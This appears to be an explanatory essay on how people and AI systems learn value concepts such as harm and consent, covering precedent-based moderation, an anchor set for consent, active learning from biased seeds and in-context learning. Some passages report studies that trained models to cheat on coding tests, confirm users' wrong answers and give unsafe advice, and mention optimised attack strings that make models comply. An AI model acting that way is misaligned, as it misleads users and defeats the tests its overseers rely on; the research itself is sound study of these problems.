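*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared decisions based on written guidelines with decisions based on past cases, for both people and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and another 60 people, recruited online, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one and marked each as a relevant precedent or not. The most common decision among the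 chosen precedents became the final decision.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the precedents were than the guidelines. For comments, the correct answer was what the moderators had done. For posts, it was the average rating from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic content.

| Community or group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts but never been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
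| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suggest that the last community was different because its moderators were lenient and tolerated ambiguity.

The participants with precedents also made their own decisions after reading the cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were no more accurate than those based on guidelines. Accuracy in these groups improved only in the binding version, where the chosen precedents determined the result. (The pattern reversed in AmItheAsshole, where free decisions gained 20 points.) This is discouraging for anyone who plans to print some examples beside a rule and hope that annotators absorb them.

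The precedents had an advantage because they came from the same record of decisions as the correct answers. The guidelines were public rules that moderators may not have followed closely, and a written list of toxic features does not show how a group uses a scale from 1 to 5. Some samples were also very small. The Coronavirus result for people is based on one batch of ten comments.

Majumdar and colleagues found much less difference between rules and examples with newer models. They gave each model either Bluesky's full written policy or examples of past decisions, ten for each of nine kinds of violation and ten for safe posts. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags). On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about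 27 of those posts were unsafe, too few for the 0.01 difference to be meaningful. Gemma 4 caught more violations with examples, raising its recall from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Other open models did worse with examples than with the policy. Using examples also cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

Most models did best with typical violations as examples and much worse with the violations most similar to the post under review. The similar violations made them flag too many posts, particularly as rude. Similar cases helped in the Reddit results, but they probably failed to help here because all of them were violations. The ten safe posts came from a collection by news media, universities and other organisations, and nobody had matched them to the post under review. A model therefore saw up to 90 close violations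 and no close harmless case. Chen and Zhang's precedents could include both kept and removed comments, so they were more likely to supply a contrast.

### A moderation system that votes with precedents

A system called CaseLaw, published in November 2026, relies on precedents on a much larger scale. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built it for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. It decides in four steps:

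1. A language model picks out the suspicious phrases in a post and summarises its topic, main claim and style.
2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure its similarity to past cases.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of the 16 votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

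Every case has its own similarity threshold. A case with a threshold of 0.80 votes on a post at similarity 0.82, while a closer case at 0.85 does not vote if its threshold is 0.90. Cases in which the harm is only implied get higher thresholds, because harmless posts can look a lot like them.

The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Lu and colleagues then added exemptions to the policy, for instance for factual discussion of one individual, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. CaseLaw needed no retraining, but its library needed new labels. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of them were in the library, so the update required thousands of new labeling decisions.

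Lu and colleagues also made the library worse on purpose, with these results.

| Library | Average F1 score, % |
|---|---|
| 40,000 cases, balanced labels, no near-duplicates | 83.8 |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0 |
| Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |
| 75% of the cases in groups of near-duplicates | 69.5 |

With the unbalanced labels, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Frequent labels can get votes in that library just because it stores so many of their cases.

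None of these tests removed a whole kind of case, but the voting procedure suggests that doing so could cause errors. If the "no consent" cases in a consent library all involve threats or sedation, a patient who cheerfully agrees because of a lie will resemble the ordinary consent cases far more than the "no consent" ones, so the vote may well be unanimous and wrong. Human review is a safeguard only if the new case is unlike everything in the library.

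The checks on the library could miss this too. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases, and a batch passed if a second review of a 10% sample reached more than 95% agreement. Later batches come from the system's own logged decisions and get a similar check. Suppose cases of deceived patients make up 3% of a batch and all of them are mislabelled. A representative sample would still show about 97% agreement, so the batch would pass and the mislabelled cases would start to count toward the labels of new ones. A reviewer would notice the errors only by checking each kind of case separately.

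### How language models generalize from examples

People and language models may infer different rules from the same examples. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared them using the number game, in which a player sees up to four numbers and judges which others belong to the same concept. It mainly tested OpenAI's o1-mini, on 255 sets of numbers that people had already judged. After seeing only the number 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, while the model accepted almost nothing except 15. When shown more numbers, the model found mathematical rules but made little use of how close numbers were to each other. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalized even less systematically.

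When the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the answers, the weight on rules was 1 for o1-mini and 0.9 for people, a small difference. Another version, which ignored how plausible each concept was beforehand and chose the smallest one that fitted the examples, explained o1-mini's caution better. When the only example is a single number, the smallest concept contains just that number.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 258 psychology experiments, including the number game. In one item the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, because 41 is odd. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so if "odd numbers" and "15 to 39" were equally plausible at the start, the size principle would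 favour the range by 2³, or 8 to 1, after three examples. The models evidently treated the tidier rule, "odd numbers", as much more plausible from the start. Wu and colleagues picked this item because models and people disagreed strongly on it, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The evidence that models learn like people is better for logical rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people learn an invented word such as "wudsy" from objects of different shapes, sizes and colours. The 112 rules ranged from "blue" to "the only blue object in its set". The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-2, and versions of Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma. On the last quarter of the objects, people and Gemma 7B were both right 84% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 81% of the time.

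GPT-4 often gave the right labels using the wrong rule. When Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rule, its labels matched the stated rule about 96% of the time. Yet its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the simpler rules, and for none of those that required comparing objects or checking the whole set. When the true rule was about the one blue object in a set, GPT-4 gave "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which fitted 82% of the labels it had seen.

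Gemma 7B matched people most closely after Loo and colleagues fine-tuned it on people's answers. It explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the best earlier Bayesian model. Fine-tuning on the correct answers instead made it more accurate but less like people, and it explained only 57.6% of the variation. The version trained on people's answers barely improved at applying rules about majority and minority colours, an idea that did not appear in the training rules.

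Later results are also mixed. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on text games with hidden rules and found that their ability to infer the rules was limited and varied by task. Models that stated the rules better tended to play more efficiently, but the link was weaker than in people (a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85), and some models may have succeeded by looking back at similar examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that, in their tasks, language models on their own did not reproduce people's behaviour. In the grid puzzles, however, LeGris and colleagues found that reasoning models oversimplified and adopted partial rules, much as people did.

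Either kind of learner benefits from cases where the most tempting short rule gives the wrong answer. For consent, that rule is "the person said yes".

### An anchor set for consent

AI developers face the same choice between rules and cases when they write documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, follows many of its principles with a sample request and a better and a worse reply, often with a note on the difference. Such pairs resemble near misses, although the replies may differ in several ways. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on reasons and keeps absolute rules for a few extreme dangers, partly out of concern that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting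 itself first.

The following set for consent combines a rule, cases and reasons. The rule is:

*A person consents to something if they show that they agree to it while able to make the decision, without anyone threatening them or deceiving them about something that would have changed their answer.*

| Role | Case | Label | Reason for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A patient hears the risks of a knee operation and signs the form. | Consent | She could decide, and she knew what she was agreeing to. |
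| Contrast: capacity | She hears the same explanation and signs the same form, but a strong sedative stops her from following it. | No consent | A signature doesn't count if the person can't make the decision. |
| Central | A neighbour asks to borrow a ladder, and the owner says "sure" without looking up from his phone. | Consent | He could have thought about it. He didn't have to. |
| Contrast: pressure | The neighbour adds that he will report the owner's illegal extension unless he gets the ladder. The owner says "sure". | No consent | The owner agreed because of the threat. |
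| Central | Ana never kisses married men. Tom truthfully tells her he is single and asks to kiss her, and she nods. | Consent | A nod is enough, and Tom told the truth. |
| Contrast: deception | Tom says the same thing, but he is married. Ana nods. | No consent | She would have refused if she had known. |
| Boundary | A manager who will soon decide on an employee's promotion asks her to appear in an advert. He doesn't mention the promotion, and she says yes. | Consent | Power alone is not a threat. A hint about the promotion would be. |
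| Boundary | A woman borrows a friend's car and hides her driving ban because she knows he would refuse. | No consent | She kept quiet to mislead him. If she hadn't known about the ban, he would have consented. |

The rule follows the ideal of consent rather than ordinary usage, so which lies matter depends on a person's own priorities. Annotators have to work out what would have changed someone's answer, so Ana's case states her view of married men explicitly.

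The central cases use a signature, a word and a nod, in three unrelated settings, so that annotators don't conclude that consent must take a particular form. The ladder case also shows that a yes given without thought can count as consent.

Each contrast case repeats a central case with one change. The patient's sedative is strong so that her incapacity is obvious. The threat over the ladder is petty because a case of blackmail for sex might suggest that pressure matters only when the stakes are high. Judging by the consent surveys, annotators are most likely to reject the label on Tom's lie, so a longer guideline should add a second lie in another setting, such as a house sale.

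The boundary cases have opposite labels so that annotators don't learn to answer "no consent" whenever they hesitate. The reason given for each case includes what would change its label. Another organisation could reasonably decide the manager's case differently, for instance to protect junior staff. It should then also change the rule, because the current one mentions only threats and deception.

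The set has four cases with each label, and this balance would matter if a system like CaseLaw started its library with these cases. Annotators should see each contrast case straight after the central case it changes, and finish with some ordinary cases. The set omits people who agree and then change their minds, and parents who agree on behalf of a child. A children's hospital would need to extend the rule to cover parents before choosing anchor examples for them.

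## Training a classifier or language model from the first examples

The eight consent cases in the previous section may be enough to brief a team of annotators, but a classifier usually needs hundreds or thousands of labelled cases. Labels cost money, so engineers often reduce the number they need with active learning, in which the current model selects the cases a person labels next. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of finding the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes". If this takes a million labels with randomly chosen cases, it takes only about 20 when each new case is the middle of the remaining gap, because every label halves the gap.

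In active learning, a model trained only on the seed set selects the first new examples for labeling. If the seed set leaves out a kind of harm, the model may never select examples of it.

### Finding the first positive cases

If 1% of a company's messages contain the harm it is looking for, labelling 1,000 random messages turns up about ten examples. Most teams therefore search for their first examples, often by keyword. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and articles that use the clearer term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of contraception. A team that knew this could search for the missing articles as well, but teams usually don't know.

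### How the gap keeps itself open

Active learning then repeats the same few steps:

1. A person labels the seeds, and the first model trains on them.
2. The model gives every unlabelled case a probability of belonging to the concept.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of cases. The most common rule, least confidence, picks those with probabilities closest to 0.5.
4. A person labels the batch, and a new model trains on everything labelled so far.
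5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the money runs out.

A subgroup missing from the first examples can be missed again at step 3. If the model gives a fraud a 0.03 probability of being harmful, about what it would give a polite greeting, the rule picks a different example. The next model is trained with no new information about fraud, so it scores fraud low again.

In the first section's invented example, the three violent seeds put the averaging learner's boundary at an injury score of 5. The learner would therefore select cases near that boundary for labeling, such as a hard shove at (5, 1). The labels may settle which shoves count as harm, but they give no information about deception.

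The loop could correct this if the unlabelled cases included a robbery that began with a trick, at (5, 9). The learner is uncertain about this case too, because it is equally far from both averages. Once a person labels it as harm, the harm average moves to (8, 3), and the probability for the plain fraud at (1, 9) rises from about 0.04 to 0.23. Mixed cases like this can help a learner recognize a kind of harm that was missing from the seeds.

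Without such a case, more labels may not help. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie in four groups along a line, and the learner must choose one cut-off and label everything to the right of it as positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | all negative |
| Second | 5% | all positive |
| Third | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
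| Fourth | 45% | all positive |

A small random seed set will probably come entirely from the two large groups. The first cut-off then falls between them, in the third group, and the learner requests all its later labels from that group. It ends up with a cut-off in the middle of the third group, which misclassifies the whole second group, for an error of 5%. A cut-off to the left of the second group would misclassify only half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%. The learner never finds that cut-off, even with unlimited labels, although its seeds were a fair random sample.

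It fails because it keeps only its current best cut-off, like the hospital annotator who remembered only the most probable meaning of "consent". Dasgupta describes methods that keep every cut-off compatible with the labels and request a label for any case that those cut-offs would classify differently. These methods would request labels from the second group, because cut-offs on both sides of it fit the seeds. Keeping track of every compatible classifier is much harder when the classifier is a neural network.

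Researchers call this problem the missed cluster effect. *DEUCE* (2025) traces it to 2006 work on text classification by Schütze and colleagues, who recommended relying more on what people already know about the subject.

A group missing from the seeds can also be the first one selected for labeling. In *Interpretable Active Learning*, Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) placed four clouds of points at the corners of a square, with the bottom two in one class and the top two in the other. The seeds came only from the bottom left and top right clouds. A boundary midway between those two clouds runs diagonally through the missing ones, so the model was least certain about the points there. The active learning process then selected those points for labeling, and the difference in certainty between the seeded and missing clouds shrank.

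The same researchers found less correction in real data on people arrested in Florida, where the model predicted who would be arrested again. They repeated the training from 150 random starting sets of 400 people each. When the model started out less certain about one racial group than about the others, it tended to remain so after 1,500 more labels. The starting gap explained 12% to 26% of the variation in the final gap, depending on the group. These figures measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when its predictions are wrong.

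The model therefore selects omitted cases for labeling if they fall near the first boundary, but not if they fall far into the negative side.

### Fifty seeds about one religion

Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning recovers omitted subgroups in practice. They used 39,488 social media comments and looked for hate speech against religious groups. Such hate speech made up 1.34% of the training comments. The seed set had 50 hateful comments and 50 others. In the biased version, all 50 hateful comments targeted Muslims, the largest group, so active learning had to find the hateful comments targeting Jews, Christians, Hindus, Buddhists, Mormons, atheists and other religions.

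They used DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, as the classifier and fine-tuned it afresh after each round. The ten rounds each added 100 labels, bringing the total to 1,100. They ran every selection rule 25 times with different random seeds. The table gives the final classifier's average recall and F1 score on the test comments.

| Selection rule | What it picks | Recall, omitted groups | Recall, Muslims | F1 |
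|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any comment | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | comments with a probability near 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| BALD | comments whose predictions vary most when parts of the network are switched off at random | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| BADGE | uncertain comments that differ from one another | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| CAL | comments like labelled ones but with different predictions | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
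| Core-Set | comments farthest from any labelled one | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | comments least like the labelled set | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Discriminative, balanced (version 1) | the same, half from comments predicted to be hateful | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Discriminative, balanced (version 2) | the same, from a pool with equal numbers predicted hateful and not | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

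Only discriminative active learning and the first of its balanced versions beat random selection on the omitted groups. They were also the only two rules that did at least as well on the omitted groups as on Muslims, so they largely removed the seeds' bias.

This would not have been visible from F1 alone. BADGE, random selection and discriminative selection had F1 scores of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16, none of them significantly worse than the best score of 0.18. Yet BADGE found only 10% of the hate speech against the omitted groups, while discriminative selection found 55%.

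Even the best of these classifiers had serious weaknesses. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every rule, and the averages for discriminative selection imply that about nine in ten comments flagged by that classifier were false alarms. A moderator could use it to pick comments for human review, but not to delete comments automatically. Its lowest recall for any religion averaged only 0.17 across runs, though this figure is rough because one religion had a single test comment.

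### Why least confidence did so badly

Silcock and Löwe explain the failure of the uncertainty-based rules much as Dasgupta would. A classifier whose only examples of hate speech target Muslims labels hate speech against other groups as not hateful with high confidence, so the rules rarely select it. Consistent with this, 61% of the hateful comments that the least-confidence rule selected for labelling targeted Muslims, compared with 36% of those left in the pool.

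But least confidence did select 69 hateful comments for labelling, about 27 of them against the omitted groups. Random selection would be expected to find only about 12, perhaps eight of them against those groups. The classifier trained on randomly selected comments nevertheless recognised far more hate speech against the omitted groups. Least confidence also did badly on hate speech against Muslims, which the seeds covered well, and its recall was only 0.05 when the seeds came from all the religions.

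The biased seeds can't have been the only problem. The rule may also collect hundreds of harmless comments that look hateful, making a classifier trained on them less likely to label any comment hateful. Silcock and Löwe did not test this explanation. The result means that a team can't be sure its harm classifier will recognise fraud just because the labelled cases include a few frauds.

### Looking for what the labelled set lacks

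Discriminative active learning comes from Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*. It trains a second classifier whose two classes are simply "labelled" and "unlabelled". If this classifier can easily tell that a comment comes from the unlabelled pool, the comment must differ from everything labelled so far, so its label should be informative. Writing Ψ(x) for the first model's internal representation of a comment x, the rule picks the comments with the highest

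P(unlabelled | Ψ(x))

Silcock and Löwe picked each batch of 100 comments in 20 groups of five. After each group, they treated those five as labelled and retrained the second classifier, so the rule did not pick many near-copies at once.

Discriminative selection ignores the first model's predictions, so it can still select comments that the model confidently misclassified. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected for labelling, 94 came from the omitted groups. The balanced versions do use those predictions, to avoid spending most of the labelling budget on harmless comments. Only about 10% of the unlabelled comments that the model predicted to be hateful were hateful, which may be why balancing reduced recall.

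Core-Set also ignores the predictions, but it did no better than random selection on the omitted groups, so ignoring them isn't enough by itself. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz note that Core-Set tends to pick isolated cases, while their rule is designed to keep the same ratio of labelled to unlabelled cases everywhere. That difference may matter, but a rule that sampled in proportion would have found about a dozen hateful comments, not 101. Nobody has yet explained the result, so a team can't assume the method will work equally well for harm or consent. In Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz's tests on images, it performed about as well as other leading methods, and none clearly beat uncertainty-based selection when the batches were large.

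### Why the omitted news topic was easier to recover

The same biased start did little harm in a second test, on news articles. The concept was "World or Sports news", which made up 1% of the articles, and the rest were about business or science and technology. All 50 positive seeds were World articles. Random selection then recovered 56% of the Sports articles, while every other selection rule recovered 86% to 91%.

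Recall was even higher for Sports than for World under every rule except random. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a classifier learns to recognise Sports articles easily once it has seen a few. Least confidence selected 219 target articles for labelling, split roughly evenly between the two topics, so many Sports articles must have scored close to 0.5 and were not the confident negatives that the theory requires. The uncertainty-based rules had an advantage here. Discriminative selection found only 83 target articles, with an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for least confidence.

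Silcock and Löwe think the main difference between the two tests is how well the classifier could identify the concept. Between 50% and 60% of the unlabelled articles it predicted to be in the target class were, compared with about 10% for hate speech. Asking about cases near the first boundary improves it if it is roughly right, but if it is mostly wrong, the questions are about the wrong cases. This explanation is plausible, but the study used only two datasets, one classifier and one labelling budget. Sports also made up about half of its target class, so the loop had more chances to find it than it would have had with a rare subgroup.

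Value concepts are probably closer to hate speech than to sports news, because fraud, neglect and assault share few words, and harmless messages mention them too.

### An earlier finding that seeds hardly matter

Earlier evidence looked more reassuring. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) ran 2,304 experiments on eight large text collections. They started a small neural classifier, FastText.zip, from different seed sets and checked whether it chose the same texts for labelling. On the news collection that Silcock and Löwe later used, the chosen sets overlapped by 68.7% with different seeds and by 70.1% with identical ones, compared with 3.7% expected by chance. Naive Bayes, an older method, depended much more on its seeds in some collections. On one set of Yelp reviews, its choices overlapped by only 16% when the seeds differed.

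Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the sampling bias known from older methods did not seem to carry over to deep models. The newer hate speech result doesn't contradict their data, because the conditions were so different:

- They drew the seeds at random, so no large subgroup was likely to be missing.
- Every class was equally common, whereas religious hate speech was rare.
- Their classifier ended up with more than 23,000 labelled news articles, against 1,100 labels in the later study.

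In both studies, the seeds made little difference on the news articles. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, had already warned about random seeds. Researchers usually draw them from an already labelled collection, often taking a chosen number from each class. A team starting a real project can't do that because it doesn't yet know which cases belong to which class.

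### Spending the labelling budget

Silcock and Löwe argue that nobody can directly correct the bias of a seed set without knowing what it lacks. Someone teaching a value concept often has at least some of this knowledge. A team can use the list of kinds of harm described earlier to search for examples of each kind and include them in the seed set before training the first model.

The list will still have gaps, so it seems wise to use several rules to select cases in each round of labelling. Some could be uncertain cases, some could be unlike the labelled set, and a small share could be random. None of these experiments tested such a mixture, but it would be a hedge when we don't know in advance whether a concept will behave like the news topics or like the hate speech.

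In *AnchorAL*, Lesci and Vlachos (2024) offer another approach, mainly for very large collections. In each round, their method picks different labelled cases from each class and searches only among the unlabelled cases most similar to them. They report that it produces better models and more balanced training sets than competing methods. But it would show annotators a fraud only if the fraud resembled a case they had already labelled, so the seed set still needs to be varied.

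### When a language model first sees lessons about harm

Most of a language model's training examples come in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from general text. Developers can add safety training during this stage and must decide when to start it. Most experiments on this timing measure the model's behaviour, which may not reveal its concept of harm. A model can refuse every request that contains the word "bomb" without distinguishing a threat from a history question. It can also correctly classify a request as harmful and still comply.

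Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model received safety data from the start, another after 20% of the tokens and a third after 60%. The second and third saw only text judged safe until then, and a fourth saw only such text throughout.

The safety data consisted of harmful web pages, rewritten to explain why the material was dangerous, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version, the researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful passages. They could then filter the model's answers with a procedure called SafeBeam, which generates ten possible continuations in parallel and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag.

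| Test | Start that did best | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, ordinary generation | 20% to 60% | behaviour |
| The same after further training on school maths | 20% | behaviour |
| Harmful requests, with SafeBeam | 0% | behaviour |
| Computer-generated attacks, with SafeBeam | 20% to 60% | behaviour |
| Separating safe from harmful text inside the model | 0% | the model's representation of harm |

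The attacks in the fourth row add a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply. Without SafeBeam, the starting time made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation. Starting early didn't make the models noticeably less capable, and under ordinary generation it slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

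The last test comes closest to examining a concept's boundary. Sam and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that divides the model's internal activations with a straight line. It separated safe from harmful web text best when the safety data had been there from the start, especially with the tags. This suggests that the model represented the difference more clearly, but it doesn't show where the model would place a doubtful case. The probe was trained on labels from another model, GPT-4o-mini, so at most it shows how well the activations match that model's harm labels. The experiment also didn't leave out any kind of harm to test whether the model would recognise it later.

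An earlier start also gives the model more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the mixture containing safety data for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. That is a good answer for the behavioural tests, but not for the probe, where earlier starts gave clearer separation. The extra data could explain that result even if order had no effect.

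It is also unclear why a delay sometimes helped. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a stable grasp of language before it can learn safety lessons properly, and that it may otherwise learn shallow tricks. This resembles the advice to show people ordinary cases before exceptions, but nobody has tested whether the cause is the same.

### How a first stage of fine-tuning changes the next

Fine-tuning often happens in stages too, and an early stage can affect how widely the lessons of a later one apply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models under a fixed system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. One prompt told the model to be a playful mentor, another a competitive person. The researchers then checked whether the trained behaviour also appeared under other prompts. They define

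narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that learned to mention goblins under a persona prompt did so in 63.8% of its answers with that prompt and 0.4% of its answers without it. Its narrowness, the difference between these rates, was about 63 percentage points.

When the researchers first trained the same behaviour with no system prompt, the behaviour was much less specific to the second-stage prompt after the second stage of training. Narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 for goblins and from 51.0 to 5.8 for cheating on coding tests. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared under other prompts.

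| Behaviour, % | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 |
| Confirming wrong answers | 52.3 | 46.1 | 70.8 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5 | 27.0 | 71.0 |

Much of the apparent broadening was left over from the first stage, particularly for cheating, which rose only from 64.5% to 71.0% after the second stage. The results are more convincing when the two stages trained different behaviours. Initial training on goblins reduced the narrowness of later training in sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) from 20.7 to 7.4, although the two are unrelated.

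In another experiment, the first stage only trained the model to continue ordinary web text under the playful mentor prompt as it would with no prompt, without teaching any target behaviour. When the model then learned to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness was −0.1, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. Matching the mentor to other personas instead reduced narrowness less, to between 7.4 and 11.6. This is good evidence that earlier training can change how far later training spreads, though for goblins narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

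Zhao and colleagues believe that a default persona influences the model under every prompt, so training that changes this persona spreads widely, while training under a very different persona stays local. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the trained behaviour tended to spread less when the training prompt's internal representation was farther from the default one. The average correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

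These results show where a behaviour appears, not which cases the model counts as harm or consent, and mentioning goblins doesn't involve judging cases at all. The sycophancy training comes closer to testing how a model judges cases. In every training example, the user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model praised it, so the examples fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". When tested on wrong answers, models trained under a persona prompt confirmed 67.1% of them under that prompt. The models may have had some of this tendency before training. Still, a few contrast cases in which the model told the user that their answer was wrong would have ruled out the broader rule.

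### Narrow examples that spread too far

A classifier trained on hate speech against one religion often missed hate speech against others, but fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on many. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports. The models then also gave unsafe advice about subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. These results are compatible because the classifier had to learn which comments belonged to a class, while the language models could probably already give bad advice on any subject, and training made them do it more often. A change in behaviour across many subjects is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a broad or accurate concept.

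The spread was also fairly predictable. If p is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. For medicine and home repairs, one line explained 97% of the variation across models and training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly by weakening what the model learned about the training subject.

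Training only the network's last three layers lowered the slope for that pair to 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. If a model's rate of unsafe advice rose from 50% to 84% on medical questions, its rate on home repair questions would rise from 20% to about 42% with the steeper slope and 32% with the shallower one. A developer who wants a lesson to stay within one subject could therefore try training only the later layers. This did not work for sycophancy, which spread about equally whichever layers the researchers trained.

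## Putting the examples in a prompt

A developer can also teach a language model a concept without training it, by putting labelled cases in its prompt. A few-shot prompt could hold the eight consent cases from the anchor set, followed by the new case for the model to label. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect its labels only while they remain in the prompt.

In a prompt, "first" therefore refers to an example's position, not to when it was learned. An annotator may form an idea of the concept from the first example before seeing the second, whereas a model has all the examples available by the time it reaches the new case. Order can still matter, because most language models process text from left to right, so they can take earlier examples into account when processing each one, but not later examples.

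Early studies suggested that few-shot prompting was erratic. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. A year later Yao Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the same examples could greatly change accuracy. Sewon Min and colleagues found that correct labels mattered less than expected, which suggested that models relied heavily on what they had already learned in training.

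### How a model looks up a label

Researchers have since traced what happens inside some models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three small ones, with three to four billion parameters each, as they labelled sentences from up to twelve examples. Many of the labels were arbitrary. "Foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" complaints, so the models had to get the meaning of the labels from the prompt. Most of the work falls to attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from one position in the text to another. In the model Qwen3-4B, the main steps are these:

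1. At each label in the prompt, about 20 heads store what kind of sentence came before it. The label "bar" becomes something like an index card filed under "complaint".
2. Other heads register whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the model mostly ignores the examples.
3. At the new sentence, about 90 heads compare its kind with the stored kinds and copy the labels that match.
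4. About two dozen heads push against the label that appeared most recently.

A model given examples in a prompt is closer to an exemplar learner than to one that averages the examples or looks for a rule, but it retains little detail from each example. When Gao and Gao replaced an example with a different sentence of the same kind, the model's answer hardly changed. The model assigns each example to a category it already has, so its existing concepts limit what it can learn from the examples. It never learned some categories, such as words with a particular third letter, however many examples the prompt contained.

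The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

### Changing the order

Gao and Gao measured each answer by its margin:

margin = ln P(right label) − ln P(other label)

An increase of 1 in the margin multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7. Shuffling twelve examples left the average margin unchanged, but in half of the prompts it moved the margin by more than 1. The average margin in one such test was 0.68, or odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the right label. A drop of 1 would make the odds about 1.4 to 1 against the right label. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss that many individual answers depend on the order of the examples.

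The average stayed level because two biases cancelled out. The heads that look up labels attend more to late examples, giving the last roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. The heads in step 4 offset this. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model was biased toward whichever label came last. The two biases may not cancel out in another model or with a different number of examples.

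Order may matter more when a model knows little about the task. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) tested eight kinds of task, from arbitrary letter-number pairs to capital cities, with the examples in 24 different orders for each. The extra influence of late examples was 43% larger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge. Kim reports a correlation of −0.49 between prior knowledge and this recency effect, with a p-value of 0.033. With eight tasks, a correlation that size would normally have a p-value of about 0.2, so this is weak evidence for a plausible idea.

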